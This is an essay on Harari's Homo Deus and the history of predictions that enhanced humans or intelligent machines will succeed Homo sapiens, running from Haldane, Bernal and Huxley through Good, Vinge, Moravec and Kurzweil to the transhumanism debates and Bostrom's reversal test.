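# Harari's Homo Deus and the claim that enhanced or artificial beings will succeed humans

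## What it means to say that humans will be succeeded

*Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, appeared in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. Harari argues that humans will use genetic engineering, implants and artificial intelligence to turn themselves into a different kind of being, or will lose their place to the machines they build. Once technology can re-engineer the human mind, he writes, "Homo sapiens will disappear". In a February 2017 lecture, published as the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he called it "very likely" that this would happen within a century or two.

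Harari came to the subject from history. His faculty page at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, lists world, medieval and military history as his original fields, and his 2002 Oxford doctorate was on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species that grew out of his undergraduate lectures. His books have sold 45 million copies in 65 languages, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Those sales partly explain why so many readers connect him with the idea that humans will be succeeded. Others had put it forward decades earlier, including transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing.

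### Forecast, evaluation and classification

In this debate, succession means that enhanced descendants or artificial beings replace present-day humans as the dominant, or the only, intelligent beings. Someone who says that humans will be succeeded may be making any of three claims: that the replacement will happen (a forecast), that it would be good or bad (an evaluation), or that the successors would not be human (a classification). A person can hold one of these claims without the others. Someone might expect succession and dread it, want it but think it impossible, or expect enormous changes to bodies and brains but still consider the people who have them as human as anyone.

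Definitions of transhumanism tend to combine different kinds of claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, defines it as a movement committed to both the "possibility and desirability" of using reason and technology to remove basic limits on human life, including ageing. This combines a value judgement with a claim that such change is possible, which is slightly weaker than a forecast that it will happen. In late 1998 the economist Robin Hanson suggested a definition without the value judgement. He described transhumanism as the expectation that, within a century or two, new technologies will probably change the world so much that our descendants will in many respects no longer be "human". This definition still combines a forecast with a claim about whether our descendants will count as human, although Hanson puts that word in quotation marks.

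Hanson then asked where the people were who believed that big changes were coming and thought them terrible, since he knew of few. He suggested that pessimists may prefer not to think about the future and leave the talking to optimists, or that most people may reason wishfully, believing in the prospect if they like it and deciding that it is unlikely if they don't. If the wishful-thinking explanation is right, the number of people who expect succession is poor evidence that it will occur. People who expect such changes and dread them are now easier to find, at least where machines are concerned. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who plainly does not welcome the outcome he predicts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely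 result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Evaluations also differ in whether they concern the process of going extinct or the state of being extinct, a distinction Torres draws. If everybody freely decided to have no children, nobody would die early or suffer violence, so a critic who cares only about the process would find little to object to. A critic who minds the absence of humans afterwards would object just as strongly as to a violent extinction. The distinction also applies to succession, since a gentle handover and a massacre might leave the same beings in charge.

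A sorting of objections by Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, shows how easily people on the two sides talk past each other. He places the objections to creating posthumans on five levels:

- it cannot be done;
- it would be too difficult, risky or expensive;
- it would be bad for society, for instance by deepening inequality;
- posthuman lives would be worse than human ones;
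- posthuman lives might be as good or better, but humans would have no reason to become posthuman themselves.

Only the first objection denies that this can happen. The next two rest on predictions about cost and consequences, and the rest concern value. Bostrom addresses the last two and sets the others aside. Even if he is right that some posthuman lives would be very good, that does not make such lives more likely. Likewise, proving that brain implants will never improve memory would not show that a better memory is a bad thing to want.

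### Succession by descent and by displacement

Humans could be succeeded in two ways. In succession by descent, people alter themselves or their children step by step until the result differs greatly from the original humans. In succession by displacement, machines take over what humans used to do and decide, while humans stay as they were and either live on in a lesser position or die out.

*Homo Deus* gives a small example of a first step in descent. In early 2015, several hundred workers at Epicenter, a technology hub in Stockholm, had microchips the size of a grain of rice implanted in their hands so that they could open doors and operate photocopiers with a wave. The chip gave them no power that a key card lacks, and nobody supposes that they stopped being human. But the process might go on through minor, voluntary changes like this one, each made for convenience and leaving room for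 another. Each generation would bring up the next and recognise its own children. Nobody would need to die early, and it might be impossible to name the year in which succession took place.

The taxi driver is an everyday example of displacement. In his 2017 lecture, Harari expected self-driving vehicles to put taxi, truck and bus drivers out of work, and doubted that a fifty-year-old driver could easily start again as a software engineer. Such a driver would lose his role, and with it his bargaining power, even though his body and mind were unchanged. Harari calls people in this position the "useless class" once machines are better than them at both their work and soldiering. If the same process extended to medicine, war and government, humans would still be alive but no longer in charge.

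In the lecture Harari predicted that Homo sapiens would disappear because people, or "at least some of us", would upgrade themselves, not because robots would kill anyone. He also warned that most people might become economically and militarily superfluous. Descent and displacement could therefore happen together, with an enhanced minority at the top and everyone else displaced, but they call for different evidence. For descent, someone has to judge when the descendants have changed enough to no longer be classified as Homo sapiens. Machines clearly aren't Homo sapiens, so the difficulty with displacement is deciding how much of the work, the weaponry and the decision-making must pass to them before they count as successors rather than tools.

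### From treatment to the posthuman

Succession by descent would proceed through enhancement, meaning an intervention that raises a capacity above the normal human range. Treatment restores a capacity that illness or injury has lowered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2026) defines enhancement slightly more widely, as any biomedical improvement beyond what health requires. A doctor who prescribes growth hormone to a child with a diagnosed deficiency is treating the child, but the same prescription for a child with normal hormone levels is an enhancement, even if that child ends up no taller than many classmates.

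Whether a drug or device counts as treatment or enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Developers of even very exotic techniques can therefore nearly always point to some patient who needs them, which makes it hard for regulators to stop enhancement by banning particular technologies. Prevention blurs the line further. Vaccines strengthen the body's resistance before people get sick, sometimes beyond the normal range, yet most people regard vaccination as ordinary medicine.

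The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that biomedical enhancements act on particular capacities, not on whole persons, and that they bring trade-offs. For example, a longer life may include a longer period of frailty. Many such interventions might leave people a little quicker and calmer but otherwise much as they are, so it would be a mistake to infer that medicine is already turning humans into another species.

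"Posthuman" means something far beyond that, and writers define it in two ways. For Bostrom, a posthuman is a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, intellect or emotion) that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, intended as a consensus statement of the movement's views, defines posthumans as beings whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* is more definite, describing becoming posthuman as becoming something that the word "human" no longer accurately describes. A being can meet Bostrom's definition without meeting the other two. A woman who is in perfect health at 170 but is otherwise like people today is posthuman by Bostrom's test, though most people would probably still call her human.

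Posthumanism, unlike transhumanism, is a school in the humanities that questions the idea of "the human" itself, including the self-contained, rational individual that much Western thought has taken as its model of a person. Bostrom notes that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in a 1999 book, used "a completely different concept" of the posthuman from his own. A transhumanist who says that we may become posthuman is making a claim about future bodies and minds, which events could refute. A posthumanist who says that we are already posthuman may mean that we no longer accept an old picture of ourselves, which could be true even if nobody ever had an implant.

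### Two senses of "human"

The word "human" has a more basic ambiguity. In the biological sense, it refers to members of the species Homo sapiens. In the moral sense, it refers to members of the moral community, who have full rights and a claim to respect. In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren (1973) used this distinction to show a flaw in a familiar argument: it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, fetuses are innocent human beings, so it is wrong to kill fetuses. Warren replied that the first premise is self-evident only if "human" has its moral sense, while the second is uncontroversial only if it has its biological sense. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

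An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that a culture of human cells in a laboratory dish is biologically human, yet no one thinks it has human rights. Warren argued that a being can also be a person without being human. She imagined a space traveller who meets unfamiliar beings on another planet and has to decide whether they are persons or a possible source of food. Their genes would not help him decide, and he would do better to look for consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. She wrote that, by the same signs, people of the next century should be ready to recognise self-aware robots or computers, if anyone builds them, as "people in the fullest sense".

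Warren acknowledged a problem with her list in a 1982 postscript. A newborn baby shows few of these traits, so a criterion broad enough to include a robot may exclude an infant. She held that killing newborns is nearly always wrong for other reasons, such as other people's wish to care for them. Critics of enhancement have a similar concern. They worry that if rights come to depend on capacities rather than on being human, infants and people with severe neurological disabilities could be among those who lose out.

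The two senses lead to separate predictions. One is that a new biological species will arise, and the other is that there will be what philosophers call post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than anyone has now. Either could come true without the other, since a new species might have the same moral status as us, and post-persons might, in principle, still be able to have children with us. The biological prediction is more demanding in one respect, because, as the earlier Stanford entry notes, hardly any of the single-capacity enhancements under discussion would be likely to stop enhanced and unenhanced people from interbreeding. If the ability to interbreed is the test, Homo sapiens could continue for a very long time after its members had become unrecognisable.

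### Why the forecast needs a criterion

How we define humanity bears on whether Harari's forecast can ever turn out true or false. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks how anyone could know that humanity had gone extinct without knowing what humanity is. She imagines a "Stupid Virus" that destroys people's ability to reason worldwide. Homo sapiens survives, but without complex language, art or science. If humanity is the species, it has survived, but people who define it by what humans can do will be inclined to say that it has ended. Finneron-Burns points out that on this second definition, humanity could also continue without any humans. She quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that standard, enhanced descendants and intelligent machines would not bring humanity to an end, because they would count as humanity themselves.

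Suppose that in 2200 everyone alive has an edited genome and an intellect far beyond any present one, but could still have children with a person from 2016. A biologist who defines species by interbreeding will say that Homo sapiens still exists. Someone who defines it by mental capacities may well say that it has disappeared, and the two could agree on every fact. Harari seems to have the mind in view. He holds that its deep structures have stayed the same since biblical times, which is why readers can still find themselves in Confucius and Sophocles, and he expects re-engineered minds to break that continuity. He suggests that our godlike descendants may differ from us as much as we differ from Homo erectus or, in the lecture, much more than we differ from Neanderthals. These comparisons convey a great difference but don't establish when a descendant stops being human. A theory of human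 nature might settle that, but the existing theories conflict.

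## Early predictions of humanity's successors, 1923 to 2005

### Artificial wombs and brains in cylinders

More than ninety years before *Homo Deus*, scientists were predicting that humans would remake themselves. On 4 February 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. In *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1923) presented his main prediction as an imaginary essay that a "rather stupid undergraduate" reads to his supervisor 150 years later. In the essay, two scientists grow the first child outside the womb in 1951. France officially adopts the method and produces 60,000 children a year by 1968. By the student's time, women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of British children.

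Haldane called this ectogenesis. It mattered for the species because it would separate sex from reproduction, so a small number of selected men and women could be the parents of the whole next generation. The student credits this selection with startling advances, including more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Haldane imagined election placards 300 years in the future that offered voters more musicians, more girls or a prehensile tail for their great-grandchildren.

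Haldane based his prediction partly on recent experiments. A researcher named Brachet, for instance, had kept rabbit embryos growing in serum for some days in 1913. Haldane also thought that nobody with power had a reason to stop research, since capitalists profited from it, rival nations needed it and the Labour Party supported it. Nor would disgust stop it, because, he observed, people find nearly every biological invention indecent at first and later treat it as natural, as they did with milking cows. But he did not predict that anything would replace humans. He mentioned the novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would reduce people to parasites and take control of the planet from them, and he ended by saying that we cannot tell whether man will survive his own gains in power. The first child conceived outside the body was born in 1978, after her mother had carried her through an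 ordinary pregnancy.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed transforming humans through surgery, because he thought selective breeding was too slow and would always be limited by flesh and blood. A person would live for 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system, and wire its nerves to instruments that could detect X-rays or radio waves. Later they would connect brains by wireless. The resulting compound mind could outlive its members, because new brains would replace old ones while the shared memories remained. Bernal also expected synthetic parts to replace individual brain cells, and thought this would not break the continuity of consciousness.

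He considered the obvious objection that people could control the same instruments from outside, with their bodies intact. He replied that the natural body and mind must become the limiting factor "sooner or later", and that mechanised people would then have the advantage. His reply is more an assumption than an argument. If the brain is the limiting factor, putting it in a cylinder will not help much, and most of the gain would have to come from linking brains together.

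Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening. He thought perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, mainly scientists and technicians, would alter themselves. He noted that evolution seldom transforms a whole way of life, and that more fish stayed in the sea than left it. The rest of humanity might live comfortably on Earth in a "human zoo", so well managed that they would not know they were being observed. In a darker version, the altered beings would reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. Bernal also saw forces working against a split, since science needs to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists feel loyal to other people, but he expected these forces to weaken.

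Bernal also saw that one could describe the outcome either as the scientists becoming a new species and leaving humanity behind, or as humanity, "the humanity that counts", changing as a body and leaving behind those too stupid or stubborn to follow. The choice between these descriptions is a matter of classification, and the second also carries an ugly value judgement.

### Huxley's transhumanism and his eugenics

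The biologist Julian Huxley gave the movement its name, but his own prediction was much milder than Bernal's. Bernal had expected a divided species, while Huxley wrote in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He defined his creed as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley argued that even the most fortunate people live far below their capacity. To change this, he recommended better education, more beautiful towns, a check on population growth and techniques for spiritual development, with no mention of implants or thinking machines.

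Yet Huxley also wrote that once enough people believed in transhumanism, the species would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man (now classified as *Homo erectus*). Harari later made much the same comparison, but Huxley expected these future beings to be human.

Huxley was a committed eugenicist. In the 1930s he supported a campaign to legalise the voluntary sterilisation of people whom doctors then labelled mentally defective. In a 1946 pamphlet on the aims of UNESCO, the United Nations agency he was about to lead, he conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted the agency to have the question examined so that what was then unthinkable might become thinkable. He was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and in a 1962 lecture he urged couples to use sperm from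 donors of outstanding quality. He opposed Nazi race theory, however, and co-wrote a book against it. Huxley did not propose selective breeding in the 1957 essay, but he wrote that "quality of people, not mere quantity" must be the aim, and he had already spent decades explaining what he meant by quality in his work on eugenics. Haldane's student similarly believes that without selection the "less desirable members of the population" would have outbred the rest and brought down civilisation, so eugenics was part of the idea from the beginning.

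### The intelligence explosion

These three predictions all concern succession by descent. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war, provided the main argument for displacement in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The passage, which Gizmodo reproduces, goes in four steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
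2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

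The first three steps follow easily from the definition. The fourth needs a further assumption, because "better" might mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by one unit, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before. The gains are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and they never add up to more than 2. If each generation adds at least as much as the last, there is no such limit. Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument in these terms, as a question about growth when a mind uses its intelligence to improve itself. Good's definition does not specify how large each improvement would be. Even growing improvements may take a long time if each new design has to wait for factories or experiments.

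Good also thought that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* correctly lists this prediction as a failure. By December 2026, AI systems outdid most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming, and they did a growing share of the work of designing their successors. That makes Good's second and third steps much less hypothetical than they were in 1965. His definition is still more demanding, since it requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest people at everything intellectual.

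In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge turned Good's argument into a prediction that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He used the word "singularity" because he thought people could not predict events directed by beings cleverer than themselves. *Technological Singularity*, another version of the paper, includes four routes: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. The last two are forms of descent, so in Vinge's account the human era could end without machines displacing people.

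Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, so he committed to a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range has about four years left. The thirty years in his abstract ran out in 2023 without an end to the human era, though some would argue that the means to build such machines already existed by then.

### From the retina to the price of a computer

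Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, had tried to calculate how much hardware a mind needs. He published the calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did similar work. The retina has about a million output fibres. Each reports on one small patch of the image, for example whether it contains an edge or a movement, about ten times a second. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such report. The retina therefore does the work of

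1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise between the two ratios, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. A typical desk computer of the time had a millionth of that power. He plotted the price of computation since the beginning of the century and found that it had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, the price would fall a millionfold in forty years, so a personal computer would match the brain by about 2030. A supercomputer would match it in a little over twenty years.

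Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the full ratio of volumes and raised the estimate to 100 trillion. Prices were by then falling faster, so he still expected a suitable $1,000 machine in the 2020s. As a check, he compared his new estimate with the power of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is only weak evidence for his estimate.

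The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He started with estimates for several parts of the brain, including the retina, the cerebellum and the regions that process sound. These suggested that the whole brain performs between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion calculations per second, which he raised to 10,000 trillion, or 10^16, to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and the singularity to occur in 2045.

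| Estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Basis | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | About ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Moravec, 1988–89 | 10^13 | Retina × 10,000 | Supercomputer by about 2010, personal computer by about 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina × 100,000 | $1,000 machine in the 2020s |
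| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Several brain regions, rounded up | $1,000 machine by around 2020 |

The first row comes from *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short history of Moravec's own forecasts. His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold in about 25 years. The expected date hardly moved from 1988 onwards, because faster falls in the price of computing offset the higher estimate.

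Kurzweil also arrived at 2045 by arithmetic. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by then, so a world that spent a trillion dollars a year on computing would add 10^35. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each come to 10^26. One year's new machines would therefore have a billion times the computing power of all humanity, the point he called the singularity. The result depends on forty more years of exponential growth and on treating calculations per second as a measure of intelligence.

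As of December 2026, Moravec's price forecast looks good. Grace (2015) found that computing prices were still close to his curve in 2015, when, by her reading of the curve, $1,000 bought about 2.3 trillion instructions per second. A $999 graphics card that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in January 2025 performs about 56 trillion arithmetic operations per second at standard precision, and more at the lower precision that AI programs use. That is roughly Moravec's 100 trillion, in the decade he named. Kurzweil's 10^16 per second for $1,000 did not arrive by 2020, and even the 2025 card is several times too slow at the lowest precision Nvidia advertises. His 2029 date for humanlike conversation looks safer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, although Kurzweil had agreed to a harder test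 with two-hour interviews.

Researchers disagreed about whether hardware was the main obstacle. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied, in effect, that programs improve when researchers get faster machines. Later developments mostly support Moravec, because the AI systems of the 2020s needed enormous amounts of computation. But supercomputers passed his original figure of 10 trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, and human-level machines did not suddenly appear. He had explained in 1998 that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer for work that one person could do for much less.

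He also misjudged the order of events. In 1989 he expected general-purpose robots in about ten years, first in factories and then in homes, and he thought human-level reasoning could be added to them by about 2030. Reasoning came first, from artificial neural networks, which he then thought were best at the kind of simple learning that slugs can do.

### A person as a pattern

Moravec expected machines to inherit the Earth and regarded them as humanity's children. Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, lists him among those who think that intelligent machines will become a new species and dominate humans. Moravec thought enhanced people had no chance of keeping up, since even a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", made of protein and with slow neurons. Kurzweil agreed with Moravec about most of the technology but expected people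 to merge with their machines, in a world that he described as still human.

Moravec proposed that people who did not want to be left behind could move their minds into computers, a process now called uploading. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a patient who lies awake in an operating room while a robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that behaves as the clump does. The surgeon runs the program beside the real neurons and compares their signals. Tiny relays then let the patient switch between the neurons and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection to the program permanent and removes the neurons. The surgeon repeats this, clump by clump, until the skull is empty. The mind is then running on a machine, and the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought.

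The button is a poor test of whether the patient's experience has changed, although it makes the story much more persuasive. If the program sends exactly the signals that the neurons sent, the patient will report that nothing has changed, even if consciousness is fading with each clump. People who doubt that the right pattern of signals is enough for consciousness therefore have no reason to trust the result, and those who already believe it don't need the test.

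Moravec believed that a person could survive the transfer of their mind to a machine. On his view, which he called pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly", so the person continues if the process does. He contrasted this with body identity, the view that a person is a particular piece of living matter, and that a machine that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere has killed someone. *Pattern Identity*, a critique of his theory, raises the question of what evidence there is that anyone could perform such a transfer. There is still very little. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not record everything that neurons do. The hardware estimates don't help much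 either. Moravec's was for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons, and he said it was probably too low for simulating the actual cells.

A deeper difficulty is that a program can run on two machines at once. Suppose a scanner records Anna's brain and two computers start running the result, one in Paris and one in Rome. If Anna is both the person in Paris and the person in Rome, then they are the same person. But they are in different cities and have different thoughts, and one could die while the other lived. They seem to be two people, so they cannot both be Anna, and neither has a better claim to be her.

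Moravec accepted both copies. He compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many times it is printed. At the moment of copying, he thought, there is one person in two places, but the copies then diverge and become two people. Destroying one immediately would kill nobody, while destroying it after a year would be murder. He admitted that he could not say when in that year the second person begins. His answer would also be little comfort to Anna if she woke from a painless scan, still in her old body, and heard that her copy was doing well and that the surgeon would now dispose of her.

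The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit had already developed a different answer, most fully in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a new body. People have survived the loss of half a brain, so if only one transplant succeeded and the patient woke with Parfit's memories and character, it would be natural to say that Parfit had survived. If both succeed, he cannot be both of the resulting people, for the same reason that Anna cannot, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. So he is neither, and strictly speaking he no longer exists. Yet his relation to each of them is the same as his relation to the single survivor in the first case. Parfit found it absurd that a second success could turn survival into something as bad as death. He concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is psychologically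 continuous with me, through memories, intentions and character, even if that person is not identical to me.

If Parfit is right, Anna need not decide which copy is her. She can say that both contain what she had reason to care about, even though neither is identical with her. This removes the contradiction in Moravec's account, but it gives up his claim that the person is never destroyed. It also assumes that psychological continuity matters in the same way whatever produces it, which many people reject. Those who think a person is a living animal will say that an upload preserves a record of Anna but not Anna herself. Parfit's argument also doesn't show that a program would be conscious, and without consciousness neither copy would be a person.

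### The forecast becomes a programme

Until the late 1980s these predictions were made mainly by individuals. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* dates modern transhumanism to the philosopher Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute. More and a law graduate, Tom Bell, started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, and the institute followed a few years later. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder, and used it for growth in intelligence, life and order. The Extropians were optimistic about technology, mostly hostile to government control, and keen on life extension and uploading. Their email list brought together many of the people who later wrote about these subjects, including Hanson.

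In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. They wanted a movement that academics would take seriously and that was less tied to the Extropians' politics. Oderberg notes that even within the movement, only a minority claimed that technology could create an entirely new species.

An international group of authors wrote the Transhumanist Declaration in the same year. It predicts that technology will radically change humanity and that it will be feasible to redesign the human condition, including ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, suffering and confinement to Earth. It calls for systematic research into these developments and their long-term consequences, openness to new technology rather than bans, forums in which people can debate what to do, and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions.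 It also claims a moral right for those who wish to extend their mental and physical capacities, including their reproductive ones, which philosophers soon defended at length. It warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could drive intelligent life extinct.

The Declaration supports the well-being of all sentient beings, and it lists artificial intellects and posthumans beside humans and animals. By 1998, an organised movement was therefore asking the public to care about the welfare of humanity's possible successors. The Declaration does not ask anyone to become posthuman or say that humans ought to give way to something else. Its appeal to individual choice separates it from the selection of parents in Haldane's story and from Huxley's eugenics.

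## The quarrel over whether to leave human nature behind, 1998 to 2010

The Transhumanist Declaration claimed a right to enhancement, and within a few years several prominent scholars had argued that societies should restrict or refuse it. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) calls these critics bioconservatives because they generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. One of them, the bioethicist Leon Kass, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, and two others, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the philosopher Michael Sandel, were members. Both sides mostly assumed that radical enhancement would become possible and argued about whether anyone should want it.

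Bostrom distinguished two fears among the critics: that becoming posthuman might degrade the people who do it, and that posthumans might threaten everyone else. Kass held the first. He thought that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising and that trying to turn him into more than a man "might be so as well". He expected mastery over human nature to end in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with its drugged and contented citizens. Bostrom replied that those citizens are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds and feelings, which is the opposite of enhancement. He thought the best protection against such rulers was to let individuals choose for themselves. Bostrom is right about the novel, but free choice may not be enough. Fukuyama pointed out that well-meaning parents and teachers, not despots, were already giving restless children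 Ritalin.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He thinks both claims follow from things most people already value.

Bostrom starts with health. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. If people that old and frail want to go on living, he argues, a much longer life in good health would probably be worth having too. He makes a similar argument about the mind. In his experience, gifted musicians are at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, so the people best placed to judge the value of more ability seem to want more of it. It would be a strange coincidence if extra ability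 stopped being worth having exactly at the present human limit.

He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley, until someone climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon. The tribe would be foolish to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley. Likewise, he argues, the lives open to beings with our capacities are a small part of all possible lives, and there is no reason to expect the best ones to be among them.

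Bostrom claims only that these considerations make his view plausible. One of his own examples exposes a weakness in the argument from the best-placed judges. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, yet most people who do become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom takes this to show that we should trust the people who are living the life in question. But it also shows how readily people become attached to whatever life they have, and that attachment would make posthumans praise posthuman life whether or not it was better than ours. As for the valley, a larger territory contains more bad land as well as more good, which is a reason to explore it before anyone settles there.

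### The reversal test

Many people think that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, even if the method were safe. They expect boredom, fiercer competition or cleverer weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) check whether such judgements come from mere attachment to the way things are by asking the same people whether it would be good to *lower* intelligence, and nearly everyone says no.

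That pair of answers has a consequence. Let G(x) stand for how good the overall results are when average intelligence is x, and let a be today's average. Someone who rejects a small change d in either direction believes that

G(a + d) < G(a) and G(a − d) < G(a).

In other words, today's average is a local peak. But most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's average were one. Anyone who thinks it is should explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. There is good evidence that people have this bias. When researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service.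 Of the customers who already had the less reliable service, 58 per cent preferred to keep it.

Evolution has probably put the size of the human heart, relative to the body, near its best value, but Bostrom and Ord don't think the same is true of intelligence. Natural selection favoured reproduction on the savanna, not happiness or skill at reading contracts. Big brains also needed extra energy when food was scarce, and large-headed babies often died at birth. Bostrom and Ord aren't persuaded by the appeal to unknown risks either, because the unknown benefits may be just as large. If a group of *Australopithecus*, apelike ancestors of ours, had debated whether to become as clever as we are, they could hardly have foreseen music or medicine.

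Transition costs are a more serious explanation. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than feet and pounds, but it may still not be worth the trouble for the United States to switch. A society fits its schools, tax rules and games to the intelligence its members happen to have, so a change in either direction would be disruptive even if a higher level would be better in the long run. Bostrom and Ord's first answer is that people would pay these costs once and enjoy the benefits permanently. They admit, however, that nobody can add up the two sides exactly, and that status quo bias could creep back into the estimate. So they propose a second test, which they call the double reversal test:

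1. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it.
2. Years later the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy will go on working, so everyone will gradually become cleverer than people were before the accident.
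3. Should the authorities add fresh poison to keep intelligence where it is? Almost nobody would say so.
4. Yet without fresh poison, society ends up where it would have been if it had simply enhanced everybody in the first place, with the same need to rewrite its textbooks and tax rules. If that result is acceptable here, its transition costs can't be a decisive objection to enhancement.

Poisoning people is wrong for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and those reasons may influence the answer at the third step. But the example works without the poisoning. If the chemical were going to vanish whatever anybody did, most people would think this was good news, which is enough for the argument.

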